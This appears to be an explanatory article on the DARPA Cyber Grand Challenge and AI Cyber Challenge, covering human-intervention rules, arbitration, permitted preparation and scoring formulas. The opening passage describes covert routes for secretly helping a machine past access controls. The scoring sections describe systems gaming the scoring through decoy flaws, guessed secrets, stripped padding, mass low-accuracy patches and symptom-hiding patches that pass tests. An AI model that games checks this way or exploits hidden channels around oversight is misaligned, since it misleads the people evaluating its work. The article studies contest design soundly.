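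A shared model account would have been harder to police. Some model companies let customers store files, which anyone with the right key can read. A team that had installed its own machine would normally have had a copy of the machine's keys, so a member could in theory have read a file the machine had left and replaced it. The telemetry came from the machine, so it would not have recorded what a person did with the same key from home. The model company's own records might have, but DARPA did not say whether its auditors would look at them.

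Public sites posed a similar problem, because a filter that allows downloads from a site may also allow uploads. The organisers could have allowed fewer sites, but blocking them all would have made some challenges impossible to build, since a machine may need to download a missing component before it can build a project.

All these routes required a team to set up the channel in advance and keep it out of the code it would have to publish. This was risky, and the help might have been worth little, because a person would have had to understand an unfamiliar project within the 6 or 12 hours that a challenge stayed open. Still, a few lines of hidden code might have been enough, whereas a cheat in 2016 would have had to get past a guarded stage.

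Evidence from the round suggests that people stayed out. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' records and discussed the contest with all seven teams, describe the machines as working "without human intervention". They attribute the machines' poor results to crashes, software bugs and exhausted resources. The group includes finalists and organisers, so it is not disinterested, but finalists also had good reason to expose a rival that had cheated.

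The apparent failures of two teams' machines are better evidence that people were kept out. The telemetry shows no activity from Theori's machine after the fourth of the round's seven phases, and none from Trail of Bits' machine after an even earlier point. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and second place was worth $1.5 million more. If either team had been able to reach its machine secretly, it would surely have restarted it.

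### Arbitration during a round

People could still make decisions about a round while it was under way. DARPA set out an arbitration procedure for problems that the organisers could not resolve themselves or thought the competitors should have a say in. DARPA explained that decisions made without the competitors might look biased.

The organisers would first take the problem to DARPA's leadership with a list of possible solutions. The leadership could choose one or consult the teams. To consult them, the organisers would post the problem and the options in a channel on Slack, the messaging service they used with the finalists. Teams would have 24 hours to consider the options. Each team leader would then email a vote to DARPA's leadership, which would count the votes and announce the decision. DARPA's programme manager would break a tie.

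Arbitration was too slow to rescue a single challenge. According to Zhang and colleagues, a full scan lasted 12 hours and a delta scan 6, so any challenge open when the problem arose would have closed before the vote. It made more sense to use arbitration for a problem that affected the rest of a six-day round, such as a fault in the competition's server or a language model that had stopped responding.

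The procedure gave teams no access to their machines, and voting on whether to extend a deadline for everyone does not help a team find a flaw. But DARPA set no limits on the options the organisers could propose, so in principle they could have asked the teams whether to restart a failed machine. The teams would have had money at stake in that vote, since a restart would help the team whose machine had crashed and hurt its rivals. In 2016, DARPA had committed in advance to an emergency plan and left the decisions to referees. The 2025 procedure was more open to the competitors, but it also let them influence the conditions under which they competed.

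### A student contest with an explicit ban

The organisers of CSAW's 2026 *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, a student contest modelled on the AI Cyber Challenge, returned to an explicit ban on human help. Students build systems that find and patch flaws in C and C++ programs, and the contest uses evaluation software from Team Atlanta. The rules require the submitted cyber reasoning system to do all the discovery and patching once a scored run begins: "Human intervention is not allowed."

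The wording is clearer than DARPA's in 2024 and 2025, but the students keep control of their machines. In the 48-hour qualification round, each team runs its own CRS and uploads the results, much as teams did in DARPA's 2015 qualifying event, so the organisers rely on checks afterwards. Each team must freeze its code before the round and hand over usage logs and a record of the steps its AI agents took. The organisers rerun the frozen code, and the five highest-scoring teams qualify only if they pass this audit.

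A second run is a good test of whether a machine can do the work, and DARPA's site visits in 2015 served a similar purpose. But a second run cannot settle every case, because fuzzers and language models both involve chance, and a machine that found a flaw without human help may fail to find it again.

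## What human help did the rules still allow?

Every machine relied on a great deal of human work done before the scored run. Its makers had built it, tuned it and often supplied it with useful data. The organisers had also designed the tasks in ways that removed some of the hardest parts of the job.

### Engineering and strategy

In the AI Cyber Challenge, each finalist had a year to improve its machine with its $2 million semifinal prize, according to Trail of Bits (2025). DARPA's *AIxCC results* reports that three of the contest's partners, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, provided technical support and each gave every finalist $50,000 of model credits for development. Two other partners, Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, advised organisers and teams throughout the contest.

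Much of the engineering was writing down how an expert would approach the problem. The team Fuzzing Brain gave its machine 23 strategies. Zhang and colleagues list 12 for full scans, eight for delta scans, two for SARIF reports and one for projects without harnesses. 42-b3yond-6ug supplied repair advice for more than 40 types of flaw. Trail of Bits divided the work into small, fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori left much more to the models. Its *AIxCC and RoboDuck* describes the team's machine as the only one with a complete process for producing PoVs without fuzzing or symbolic execution.

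AI tools did some of this preparation. They wrote more than 90% of Fuzzing Brain's code from the team's instructions.

People also had to decide in advance how a machine would behave in situations they would not see. Three machines could submit a patch for a flaw they had not proved, which risked a penalty, so their makers programmed them to delay such patches. Theori's machine waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain's until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse's until 30 minutes before the deadline.

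Some of these decisions turned out badly. Team Atlanta allowed its machine 30 minutes to patch each flaw, so that it could handle dozens of tasks at once. Building Wireshark took most of that time, and the machine failed to patch a flaw that one of its own patching programs could fix in the laboratory. Someone watching the run could have raised the limit, but the ban on human help prevented the team from changing it.

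### Inputs collected beforehand

A fuzzer works better if it starts from valid inputs, called seeds, than from random bytes. To test a PDF reader, for example, it helps to have some PDF files. Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven finalists had collected seeds before the contest, mostly from public fuzzing databases and the code-hosting site GitHub. During the run, some machines chose seeds by comparing file formats or the names of harnesses. Theori's machine measured how much of the program each seed reached.

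The projects were secret, but the teams could make good guesses about them. In *AIxCC recap*, lkmidas (2025) recalls that the organisers were very ambitious about the variety of projects in 2023. By the final, every project had to work with OSS-Fuzz, a public Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. A team could so collect seeds for many of the projects it might face, and some of those seeds probably came from years of fuzzing the same software.

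The seeds were unlikely to trigger the planted flaws on their own, because the organisers had written most of those flaws for the contest. A seed could help the fuzzer reach the right part of a program, but the machine still had to find an input that triggered the flaw. Collected seeds were not essential, since Trail of Bits came second and Fuzzing Brain came fourth without any.

Machines could also make their own seeds during the run. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes Grammar Guy, a component of Shellphish's system that used a language model to write rules for a file format or protocol. It then refined the rules according to how much of the program the resulting inputs reached. People had designed this procedure, which the machine used to write the rules for each program.

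### Custom models and stored answers

In the 2025 final, teams could train their own language models. DARPA had to approve each model at least seven days before a round opened. The organisers also had to be able to reproduce it, so teams had to give them the training data and the scripts for preparing it. Teams had to publish the finished model, but not the data. For the scored round, the approval deadline was 19 June, two weeks after the last practice round opened, which left little time to retrain a model that had done badly.

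DARPA also banned what it called "pre-baking". A team could not build a model that matched known projects to known flaws, like a lookup table, and then submit its entries until one scored. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* describes the rule as a ban on training a model to memorise past vulnerabilities in open-source software.

Another rule prohibited machines from comparing a challenge with their own copy of the original project. Such a comparison could have exposed everything the organisers had added, turning a full scan into something like a delta scan. The rules also prohibited machines from looking for signs of the organisers' writing style in the code.

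The rules allowed people to teach a machine how to look for flaws but not to give it the answers. The commercial models blurred this distinction, since their makers had trained them on large amounts of public text and code, which probably included reports of old flaws. Rules for the teams could not undo that training, so the organisers modelled most planted flaws on old ones without copying them, so that a model could not just recall the answer.

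Two teams each trained a custom model, but only Team Atlanta used its own in the final, to help find code relevant to a patch.

### Practice rounds

The three unscored rounds of 2025 gave people their best chance to correct a machine under realistic conditions. DARPA scheduled them to open on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June. It promised to announce each round's budgets, time limits and number of tasks at least 30 days ahead, so teams could plan how their machines would divide resources.

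Under the plans Trail of Bits describes for the first two rounds, each machine would have $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for language models. The first round would have only two tasks, both delta scans, with 48 hours for each. The second would have all types of task, with eight hours for a delta scan and 24 for a full scan. These terms were more generous than those of the semifinal, in which, according to Trail of Bits, a machine had four hours and $100 of model use per task.

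After each round, each team received its machine's telemetry and a record of the machine's exchanges with the competition server. DARPA banned teams from sharing this data with one another, so each team had to learn mainly from its own machine's failures.

Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* shows how the practice rounds helped its machine, Buttercup. In the first round, Buttercup found and patched a flaw in both tasks for about $1,000. In the second, a problem with the length of a filename crashed it after three of 18 tasks. When the team later reran the round, Buttercup succeeded on every task. In the third round, it found or patched flaws in 20 of 26 tasks. Without the practice rounds, the filename problem might have surfaced in the scored round, when nobody could have fixed it.

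The organisers also practised, holding internal rounds from January to March 2025 to test their own systems. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes a practice task that used the database program SQLite, in which the team's machine found the planted flaws and many crashes that the organisers had not intended.

Teams in the Cyber Grand Challenge could also rehearse. DARPA held two practice events in the same format before the qualifying event, and after each one it released scores that a team could match to its own submissions. It also promised to publish the source code of the new programs before the next event. Finalists could later test their patches on DARPA's scoring system, but DARPA withdrew that access before the final. After that, each machine had to estimate without DARPA's system whether a patch would lose more points than it saved.

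### What DECREE simplified

In 2016, DARPA helped the machines by simplifying the software they had to analyse. DECREE's seven system calls let a program end, obtain or release memory, wait for, receive or send data, and get random numbers. A program could not save files or open connections. Each new connection started a fresh copy of the program, so earlier visitors could not affect later ones.

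These limits removed several difficult problems. A symbolic execution tool needs a description of what each system call can do, and seven calls are far easier to describe than several hundred. The machine did not have to search for the places where an attacker's data could enter a program, because all of that data came over a network connection. It also did not have to look for flaws that appear only after a particular sequence of visits.

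DARPA also narrowed the range of targets. All the programs were written in C-family languages and ran on 32-bit Intel x86 processors. The planted flaws were all familiar kinds of memory errors, and DARPA published a list of examples in advance.

DARPA also gave the machines an exact test of success, so they never had to determine whether odd behaviour was a security problem. In the qualifying event, a proof of vulnerability had to cause a crash typical of a memory error. In the final, it had to either make the program jump to an agreed address with an agreed value in one of the processor's registers, or read secret data from the program's memory.

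Understanding the unfamiliar compiled programs was still hard. For the qualifying event, DARPA provided recordings of normal network traffic for some programs, but warned that the recordings might be incomplete.

DARPA also had a safety reason for using an artificial system. DECREE programs could not run anywhere else, so an attack written for one would have been useless against ordinary computers, and researchers could experiment safely.

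### What the organisers supplied in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge used real software, which might depend on dozens of other components and need to be compiled in its own way. The organisers simplified the work around the software instead.

The organisers supplied a standard set of commands for building and running each project, so a machine did not have to work out how to compile unfamiliar code. They also supplied the harnesses, which ranged in number from one for the video decoder dav1d to 55 for the network-analysis library nDPI. Writing a harness means choosing which part of a project to test, working out how other software calls it, and setting it up to accept raw bytes. With a finished harness, a machine could start fuzzing almost at once. The organisers often provided functional tests too, so a machine could check whether its patch had broken anything.

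DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that allows a crash reachable through a harness. The machines therefore did not have to decide whether a weakness mattered, but the definition left out any flaw that the harnesses could not reach or that did no visible damage. It could also cover flaws that would not normally cause a crash, because testers can build a program with sanitizers, checks that stop it when it does something forbidden. The planted Java flaws included some that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder or run commands.

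A delta scan also gave the machine a strong clue about where to start looking. In the delta scans with planted flaws, the code change was between 163 and 1,407 lines long. One change to Wireshark was 354 lines long, in a project of 4.9 million lines. The machine might still have to look outside the change, because a change can expose a flaw in older code.

The clue seems to have helped a great deal. Zhang and colleagues counted 22 planted flaws that the machines found but a standard fuzzer missed under laboratory conditions. Fifteen of these were in delta scans, which contained only 30 of the 63 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the machines using the changes as hints. Nobody tested the machines on the same flaws without the changes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

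### One delta scan from receipt to submission

One task in the final used FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling a computer remotely. It had about 457,000 lines of code and seven harnesses. The organisers added a buffer overflow as part of a 373-line change across ten files. The standard fuzzer missed the flaw in three runs of up to six hours, but at least one finalist's machine found it.

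The table lists the steps a typical machine took to complete the task, based on methods that several finalists shared. The order is approximate because a machine could do several steps at once.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose FreeRDP and write a change that contains a flaw | Organisers |
| Write the prompts, search strategies and time limits | Team, beforehand |
| Collect seeds for likely projects | Team, beforehand |
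| Send the code, the change, the harnesses, the build commands and a six-hour deadline | Organisers |
| Build the program with sanitizers and choose seeds for each harness | CRS |
| Read the change and pick out suspicious functions | CRS |
| Run fuzzers, and have a language model write a script that produces a promising input | CRS |
| Try inputs through the harnesses until one causes a crash | CRS |
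| Submit the input as a PoV, naming the harness and sanitizer | CRS |
| Repeat the crash to confirm the PoV | Organisers |
| Send a SARIF report that describes the flaw | Organisers |
| Judge whether the report is correct and give a reason | CRS |
| Write a patch, rebuild the program, and check that the PoV no longer works | CRS |
| Submit the patch and link it to the PoV and the report | CRS |
| Apply the patch, rebuild the program and run the functional tests | Organisers |

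The team had done its work without having seen this flaw. The organisers, who had created the flaw, gave the machine two clues, the change and the SARIF report. The report was correct, but others were false and the machine had no way to distinguish them in advance, which made the report less useful.

### Preparation and assistance

The preparation that the rules allowed does not mean that the runs were secretly assisted. People build every machine, so if their preparation counted as assistance, no machine could work alone. Human experts also rely on teachers, tools and notes, and people don't usually say that an expert who uses them in an examination had help with the answers.

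DARPA's 2015 ruling on debugging offers a better test, because it depended on whether a person had studied the challenge programs. By that standard, a prompt or seed written before the round is legitimate, because its author had not seen the challenge. The clues in the tasks, by contrast, came from people who knew the answers, but every machine received the same ones, so they gave no team an advantage.

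Many of the clues also resemble what a machine would have in ordinary use. Maintainers normally review changes one at a time, so a tool that helped them would also receive each change. Projects in OSS-Fuzz already have harnesses and build commands, so the contest was a fairly realistic test of unattended work on those projects. It was a much weaker test for software that nobody had prepared for fuzzing.

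### Tasks without harnesses

The final included five tasks without harnesses, but they were unscored, so a team would have gained no points for building a system that could write harnesses. DARPA described these tasks as voluntary research, gave them no separate budget, and said it would never send them at the same time as scored tasks.

There is some evidence that the 2025 machines would have struggled with unprepared projects. Even in the scored tasks, small departures from the usual OSS-Fuzz setup caused failures. One task based on the image library libavif started its fuzzer in an unusual way. The tasks based on PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, downloaded their own copy of a fuzzing tool instead of using the version the machines had installed. Zhang and colleagues list both among the reasons machines missed flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could find.

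The paper's suggestions for future contests include "full autonomy", meaning that machines would generate harnesses and cope with arbitrary build systems. It also calls the 2025 run "fully autonomous", but only in the narrower sense that the machines worked without human help during the run. They did not have to do the whole job from an unprepared project.

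## What did the scoring reward, and what could it reveal about autonomy?

Both contests rewarded results. DARPA's computers tested the PoVs and patches that each machine submitted, but did not check how the machine had produced them.

### The 2016 formula

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organisers designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final event, a machine received a score for each program in each round, and its total was the sum of these scores:

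$$\text{Score} = \text{Availability} \times \text{Security} \times \text{Evaluation}$$

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1. The organisers tested whether the machine's copy of the program still worked and how much more time and memory it used than the original. The score was the worse of the two results. DARPA allowed up to 5% more running time or memory and a 20% larger file without a penalty.

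Security was 2 if no rival broke into the copy during the round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was $1 + x/6$, where $x$ is how many of the machine's six rivals it broke into, so it ranged from 1 to 2.

Suppose a machine's copy of a program works perfectly, no rival breaks into it, and the machine breaks into three rivals' copies. The machine earns 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 points for that program in that round. If any rivals break in, whether one or all six, the score falls to 1.5. If none do but a poor patch has cut availability to 0.8, the score is 2.4. The maximum was 4 points per program per round.

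The organisers multiplied the factors because they wanted every part of the job to matter. But security and evaluation could not fall below 1 in the final, so a machine that did nothing earned 2 points a round for each program that no rival broke into, and 1 point for each program that a rival did. With up to 30 programs in play at once, it could earn as many as 60 points a round. A machine that had stopped working would have kept collecting these points, so a respectable total did not prove that the machine had done much reasoning.

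The qualifying event had used a stricter formula with the same three factors. Security was zero unless the patched program stopped at least one of the organisers' own PoVs, so a machine that returned the original program or only attacked scored nothing. A perfect patch was worth 2 points, and a working PoV doubled that to 4. The organisers relied mainly on their own PoVs because the event was open to anyone online. They feared a team might register fake rivals, have them submit attacks it already knew how to stop, and collect the points for stopping them.

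### The price of a patch

In the final, each time a machine submitted a patch, its copy of the program went out of service for a round. If it submitted a patch in round 10, its copy was down and scored zero in round 11, and the patched version started running in round 12. During round 11, rivals could download the patched version and look for flaws in it.

The organisers made a patched program lose a round's points to imitate ordinary business, where downtime is expensive, and to discourage machines from replacing programs over and over. This made patching a gamble. If a machine has no working attack on a program, its unpatched copy earns 2 points in a quiet round and 1 in a round when a rival breaks in. A perfect patch earns nothing in the first round and 2 in every round after that. Patching in advance therefore loses 2 points and regains 1 for each later round in which a rival would have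 broken in, so the machine comes out ahead only if there are at least three such rounds. If a rival is already breaking in every round, patching loses only 1 point at first, and the machine comes out ahead after two more rounds.

A patch that halved availability also gained nothing, because it earned 1 point a round, the same as leaving the flaw in place and being attacked. Because the factors were multiplied, a machine that was breaking into all six rivals also lost its attack points for that program during the downtime, so it lost twice as many points that round as it would have without those attacks.

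In an ordinary capture-the-flag game, the players would argue about such choices. In the final, each machine had to determine on its own whether a rival had broken in and whether a patch was worth the downtime, and estimate how long a program would remain in play. DARPA had promised to plan at least ten rounds for each program, but it gave the machines no advance notice of when it would withdraw one.

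Several machines made poor decisions about when to patch. Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, so the best policy was usually to wait for an attack before patching. Price and colleagues describe one machine that replaced all but three of its programs, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. It restored the original if it detected that a patched program was performing poorly, but it sometimes discarded a good patch because an unrelated program was using too much of the processor. Another machine generally waited for a break-in before patching, but then kept its patch even when availability had fallen to zero. Its makers later said that they had made a last-minute decision to remove the code for handling poor availability.

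Nobody made these decisions during the game, but people had set the policies behind them by guessing beforehand how often rivals would attack.

### Tricks that earned points

People had also studied the scoring for weaknesses. The organisers wanted machines to repair the specific flaw in each program, not wrap the whole program in general-purpose protection, and they expected the penalties for extra time and memory to encourage this. But the programs were so small that even a modest repair could increase their time or memory use by a large proportion. The organisers therefore padded each program with an embedded PDF and a calculation on its contents, neither of which the program needed. Teams could discover before the final that the padding was safe to remove, and removing it freed time and memory for the general-purpose protection the organisers had hoped to discourage.

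One team had its machine add a decoy to most of its patched programs. The decoy was a buffer overflow that was easy to find, but nobody could reach it during the game because the processors in the final behaved differently from common analysis tools. Several rivals aimed attacks at it. Another team's PoVs went into an infinite loop after scoring, to tie up the victim's processor.

The scoring did not penalise failed attacks. A machine could launch up to ten at each rival's copy of a program in every round. One machine guessed at the secret data it was supposed to steal, and once guessed correctly. The organisers' computers could not distinguish this from a real theft because they checked only whether the data was right.

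The machines carried out these tricks alone, and the points were legitimate. But some of the points reflected a person's understanding of the game more than a machine's ability to analyze programs.

### The 2025 formula

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge there were no live attacks, and a machine could not earn points by doing nothing. It received a score for each challenge, and its total was the sum. DARPA gave the formula as

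$$\text{Challenge score} = AM \times (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)$$

$VDS$ is the vulnerability discovery score, for PoVs, and $PRS$ is the program repair score, for patches. $SAS$ is the score for judging SARIF reports. $BDL$ is the score for bundles, which are groups of submissions that a machine marks as concerning the same flaw. $AM$ is the accuracy multiplier, which reduces the total if too many submissions are wrong.

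A PoV was worth up to 2 points, a patch 6 and a SARIF judgment 1. As DARPA (2025) pointed out when it released the scoring guide, patching therefore counted three times as much as finding. Each value shrank steadily to half by the deadline, according to the time multiplier

$$\tau = 0.5 + \frac{t}{2T}$$

where $t$ is the time left and $T$ is the total time allowed. For SARIF reports, the clock started when the organisers sent the report.

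Bundling a PoV with a patch added half their combined value to the score. If the machine also linked them correctly to a SARIF report, it earned 3 more points. A single wrong link turned the bundle's value into a penalty. A machine that did everything correctly and immediately could earn 16 points for one flaw, including 7 for the bundle.

The table gives a worked example of a more ordinary case, in which a machine submits a PoV halfway through a challenge and a patch with a quarter of the time left. The machine pairs them correctly but also makes three bad submissions.

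| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PoV with half the time left | 2 × 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Patch with a quarter of the time left | 6 × 0.625 | 3.75 |
| Bundle that pairs them | 0.5 × (1.5 + 3.75) | 2.625 |
| Total before the accuracy multiplier | 1.5 + 3.75 + 2.625 | 7.875 |
| Accuracy multiplier, with 3 of 6 submissions accurate | 1 − 0.5⁴ | 0.9375 |
| Challenge score | 7.875 × 0.9375 | 7.38 |

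If the machine had paired the PoV with the wrong patch, it would have lost 2.625 points for the bundle instead of gaining them, leaving a total of 2.625 before the multiplier. The three bad submissions together lowered its score by less than half a point.

### How much a wrong answer cost

The accuracy multiplier was

$$AM = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the accurate share of the submissions that counted in that challenge. Raising the inaccurate share to the fourth power makes the penalty tiny until accuracy is quite poor.

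| Accurate submissions | Accuracy multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.9961 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 6% |
| 40% | 0.8704 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.6836 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.3439 | 66% |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wanted to deter spam without discouraging experiments. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, states that false submissions significantly reduced the overall score, but this was true only for a machine that made many of them.

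At moderate accuracy, guessing raised a machine's expected score. Suppose the machine in the example had made no mistakes and had a doubtful patch for another flaw ready just before the deadline, when a correct patch was worth 3 points. A wrong patch would have lowered its score by about 0.03 points, so submitting it was worthwhile if it had a 1% chance of being right. If the machine had already made three bad submissions, the patch would have needed about a 10% chance. That is still a very low standard, since a maintainer who received nine bad patches for every good one would probably stop reading them.

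Verdicts on SARIF reports were also easy to guess. Each machine had to explain its verdict, but only the verdict affected the score. Eight of the 13 reports were correct, so a machine that called every report correct would have been right eight times. 42-b3yond-6ug's machine got the most right, with ten.

The penalty still affected the ranking. Only 32% of the 63 counted patches from Theori's machine were accurate, and it lost 16.3 points. Without the penalty, the team would have placed second. Fuzzing Brain's machine lost 13.5 points, with 23% of its 60 patches accurate. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. DARPA calculated accuracy separately for each challenge, so such a burst could not reduce a machine's score on the others. Fuzzing Brain lost only 8% of its total despite its low accuracy.

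### Sorting without a person

A fuzzer may produce thousands of crashes from a handful of flaws. Usually a person decides which crashes share a cause and throws out the ones that nobody can reproduce. In the final, the machine had to do this, and DARPA's rules on duplicates determined how careful it had to be.

Duplicate PoVs did not count against accuracy if they worked, but they could reduce a team's points, because only the last PoV for each flaw scored and later ones were worth less. Lacrosse's machine produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, which the organisers recorded as one accurate submission.

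DARPA was much stricter about patches. If a machine submitted two patches for the same flaw, normally only the later one scored and the other counted as inaccurate. A patch that would not build or that fixed nothing also counted as inaccurate. However, a patch that built correctly but failed the functional tests did not affect accuracy. DARPA reasoned that programmers routinely revise a patch after a failed test, and that a machine might have no way to run the tests itself.

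All seven machines therefore submitted PoVs as soon as they had them, but most were more careful with patches. The machines from Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug each looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every PoV it had found. 42-b3yond-6ug's machine did this once an hour. Shellphish's machine waited at least 60 minutes before submitting a patch, in case a better set turned up. In a six-hour challenge, an hour's delay lowered a patch's score by half a point.

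It was easy to group crashes incorrectly. The organisers planted five buffer overflows in one function of shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, and the resulting crashes differed only by line number. Machines that grouped crashes by function counted all five as one flaw. But a machine that treated every slightly different crash as a new flaw would have written many duplicate patches.

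Accounts differ on how much this sorting mattered. The day before DARPA announced the results, Trail of Bits judged that the teams' approach to patching and their grasp of the scoring were probably the most important factor in the ranking. But Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' data, found that most of the difference came from whether a machine kept running.

Although DARPA gave accuracy little weight, it is the part of the score that best shows how well a system can work without an expert. If a system submits 60 patches and a person has to find the 14 good ones, it has saved less labour than its total suggests.

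### Testing patches against every team's PoVs

A patch can stop one input but leave the flaw open to others. In the final, a patch therefore had to stop every known PoV for at least one flaw, including PoVs from the organisers and rival teams. DARPA's guide gives an example in which one flaw has five PoVs, four from three teams and one from the organisers. A patch that stopped only four of them would not have counted as fixing the flaw.

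DARPA's first draft of the scoring, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023), had proposed testing a team's patches only against that team's own PoVs and a private set from the organisers. A machine would score only for patching a flaw it had already found. According to Zhang and colleagues, the semifinal showed that this was unfair to machines that wrote good patches but were poor at finding flaws. In the final, the organisers tested patches against PoVs from every team, so a machine could score for a patch even if it had not found a PoV of its own.

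The organisers tested the patches after each challenge had closed, so a machine could not see its rivals' PoVs and adjust. Its patch had to fix the cause of the flaw well enough to withstand inputs the machine had never seen. The test was demanding if several rivals had found the flaw in different ways, but if none had found it, the organisers had only their own PoVs to test the patch with.

Even a demanding test can miss a bad patch. In the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws and the organisers' PoVs to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and to a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's machine. Two experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and found mistakes in 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches stopped an infinite loop by adding an arbitrary limit instead of fixing its cause. One, for the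 image library libavif, prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

PoVs from seven teams might have exposed some of these mistakes, but not the wrong colours, because a PoV shows only whether a program crashes.

### Human review after the run

In 2016 the organisers kept human judgment out of the scoring almost completely. Price and colleagues explain that there would be too many submissions to score by hand, so they ruled out "expert judgment" of any kind. DARPA would have had experts rank the teams only if they were still tied after its tiebreaker had discarded one round after another.

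DARPA began the AI Cyber Challenge with the same idea. Its 2023 draft proposed using linters, programs that check code for poor style, as a substitute for a maintainer's opinion. A patch would have earned 5% more if the linters found no problems. DARPA admitted that there was no widely accepted way to measure whether maintainers would accept a patch.

The formula for the final has no such bonus. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, reports that the organisers manually validated the submitted patches after the competition ended.

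Reviewers could reject a patch that changed the harness, the functional tests, or any code outside the project's main language. DARPA also banned what it called "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a flaw. Its example is a program that releases the same piece of memory twice, which a machine might "fix" by never releasing any memory. DARPA treated patches as malicious if they added features or helped the program escape the sanitizers. A team that submitted either a Superman defense or a malicious patch could be disqualified as well as lose points.

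Reviewers could also reject a PoV if the fault was in the organisers' harness rather than in the project. Such a PoV earned nothing, but it did not reduce the machine's accuracy.

This review was not human assistance, because nobody received a reviewer's opinion until the machines had finished. During the round, the machines could check whether a PoV had worked or a patch had passed its tests, but those answers came from the organisers' computers and were available to every machine. If a reviewer had told a machine during the round that its patch treated only a symptom, and the machine had tried again, that would have been assistance, even if the reviewer had written no code.

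The review made the scoring less autonomous than the machines. People helped decide which patches counted, and in a close contest their decisions could have changed the winner.

### Why a score cannot show who did the work

The organisers of both contests deliberately ignored how a team solved a problem. Price and colleagues thought that, to be fair, the scoring should neither require nor forbid any particular method of finding or fixing flaws. DARPA's 2023 draft has a similar principle, called neutrality. This sensibly let a fuzzer compete with a language model on equal terms, but it also meant that a patch written by a person would have earned as much as the same patch written by a machine.

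DARPA made autonomy a condition of taking part, separate from scoring. The 2023 draft requires each machine to be "entirely autonomous" and bars teams from intervening while it is running, an explicit ban that is missing from the March 2024 rules and the later guides. None of the draft's scoring formulas includes a term for whether teams intervened.

A machine's submissions might hint at whether it had human help, since a person would have had no good reason to submit 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. But a little help could have changed the ranking, as it could have in the 2015 qualifying event. In the 2025 final, a flaw that a machine found, patched and correctly paired halfway through a challenge was worth 9 points before any accuracy penalty, slightly more than the 8.7-point gap between second and third place. Secret help with a single flaw could therefore have decided second place without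 making the team's total look unusual, and only the controls on access to the machines could rule that out.

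## How did the 2016 systems do alone, against human teams and with human help?

### The qualifying event

In June 2015, 28 teams had 24 hours to find and patch flaws in 131 programs, each with at least one flaw planted by DARPA. LegitBS reports that the teams together found flaws in more than 99 of the programs, or about three quarters.

Individual machines found fewer flaws. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), the company's machine found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94 to remove flaws. It still came ninth, two places short of the final, which the company blamed on one "fatal flaw" that had lowered its score. Trail of Bits concluded that the event proved "without a doubt" that a machine could automate the actions of a talented software auditor. This goes too far, because an auditor does not normally know in advance that every program contains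 a memory error, and has to decide what a crash means as well as cause one.

Team Shellphish's machine, one of the seven that qualified, was hardly finished. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the team built it in two and a half weeks, and it crashed more often than the programs it was supposed to crash. Much of its success probably came from combining existing tools, above all the fuzzer AFL, which all seven finalists later used.

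### The final

The final of August 2016 is better evidence of what the machines could do alone, because their makers could not intervene. It had 96 rounds according to the referees' log, though some accounts say 95. DARPA numbered them from 0 to 95.

The machines received 82 programs and proved flaws in 20 of them. The table gives the standings, with attack figures from Team Shellphish. An attack seems to count once per rival for each round in which it worked.

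| Machine (team) | Points | Programs it broke into | Successful attacks | Programs on which rivals broke in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
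| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

DARPA's auditors confirmed the first two places on 5 August. Confirming third place took two more days because the auditors' software had tested some PoVs against the wrong programs. DARPA did not rank the other four finalists in its announcement, but their totals are in the data it released.

According to the log, all seven machines had launched a successful attack by round 5, about 40 minutes after the start. They also found flaws that the organisers had not meant to include. In the email quoted by Auto, Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, wrote that at least five of the 20 programs had unintended flaws.

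But most of the flaws the machines proved were of an easy kind. Eagle describes the majority as stack overflows, which are buffer overflows in the memory where a program tracks the functions it is running. In Eagle's opinion, only one successful PoV properly exploited the heap, the pool from which a program takes extra memory as needed. Each program managed its heap in its own way, so to attack it the machines had to work out a design they had never seen before.

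Exploiting a flaw was also much harder than finding it. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced attacks for only 15. A programming mistake caused part of this gap by stopping the system from attacking programs made of several parts. Under the rules of the qualifying event, the crashes alone would have been enough.

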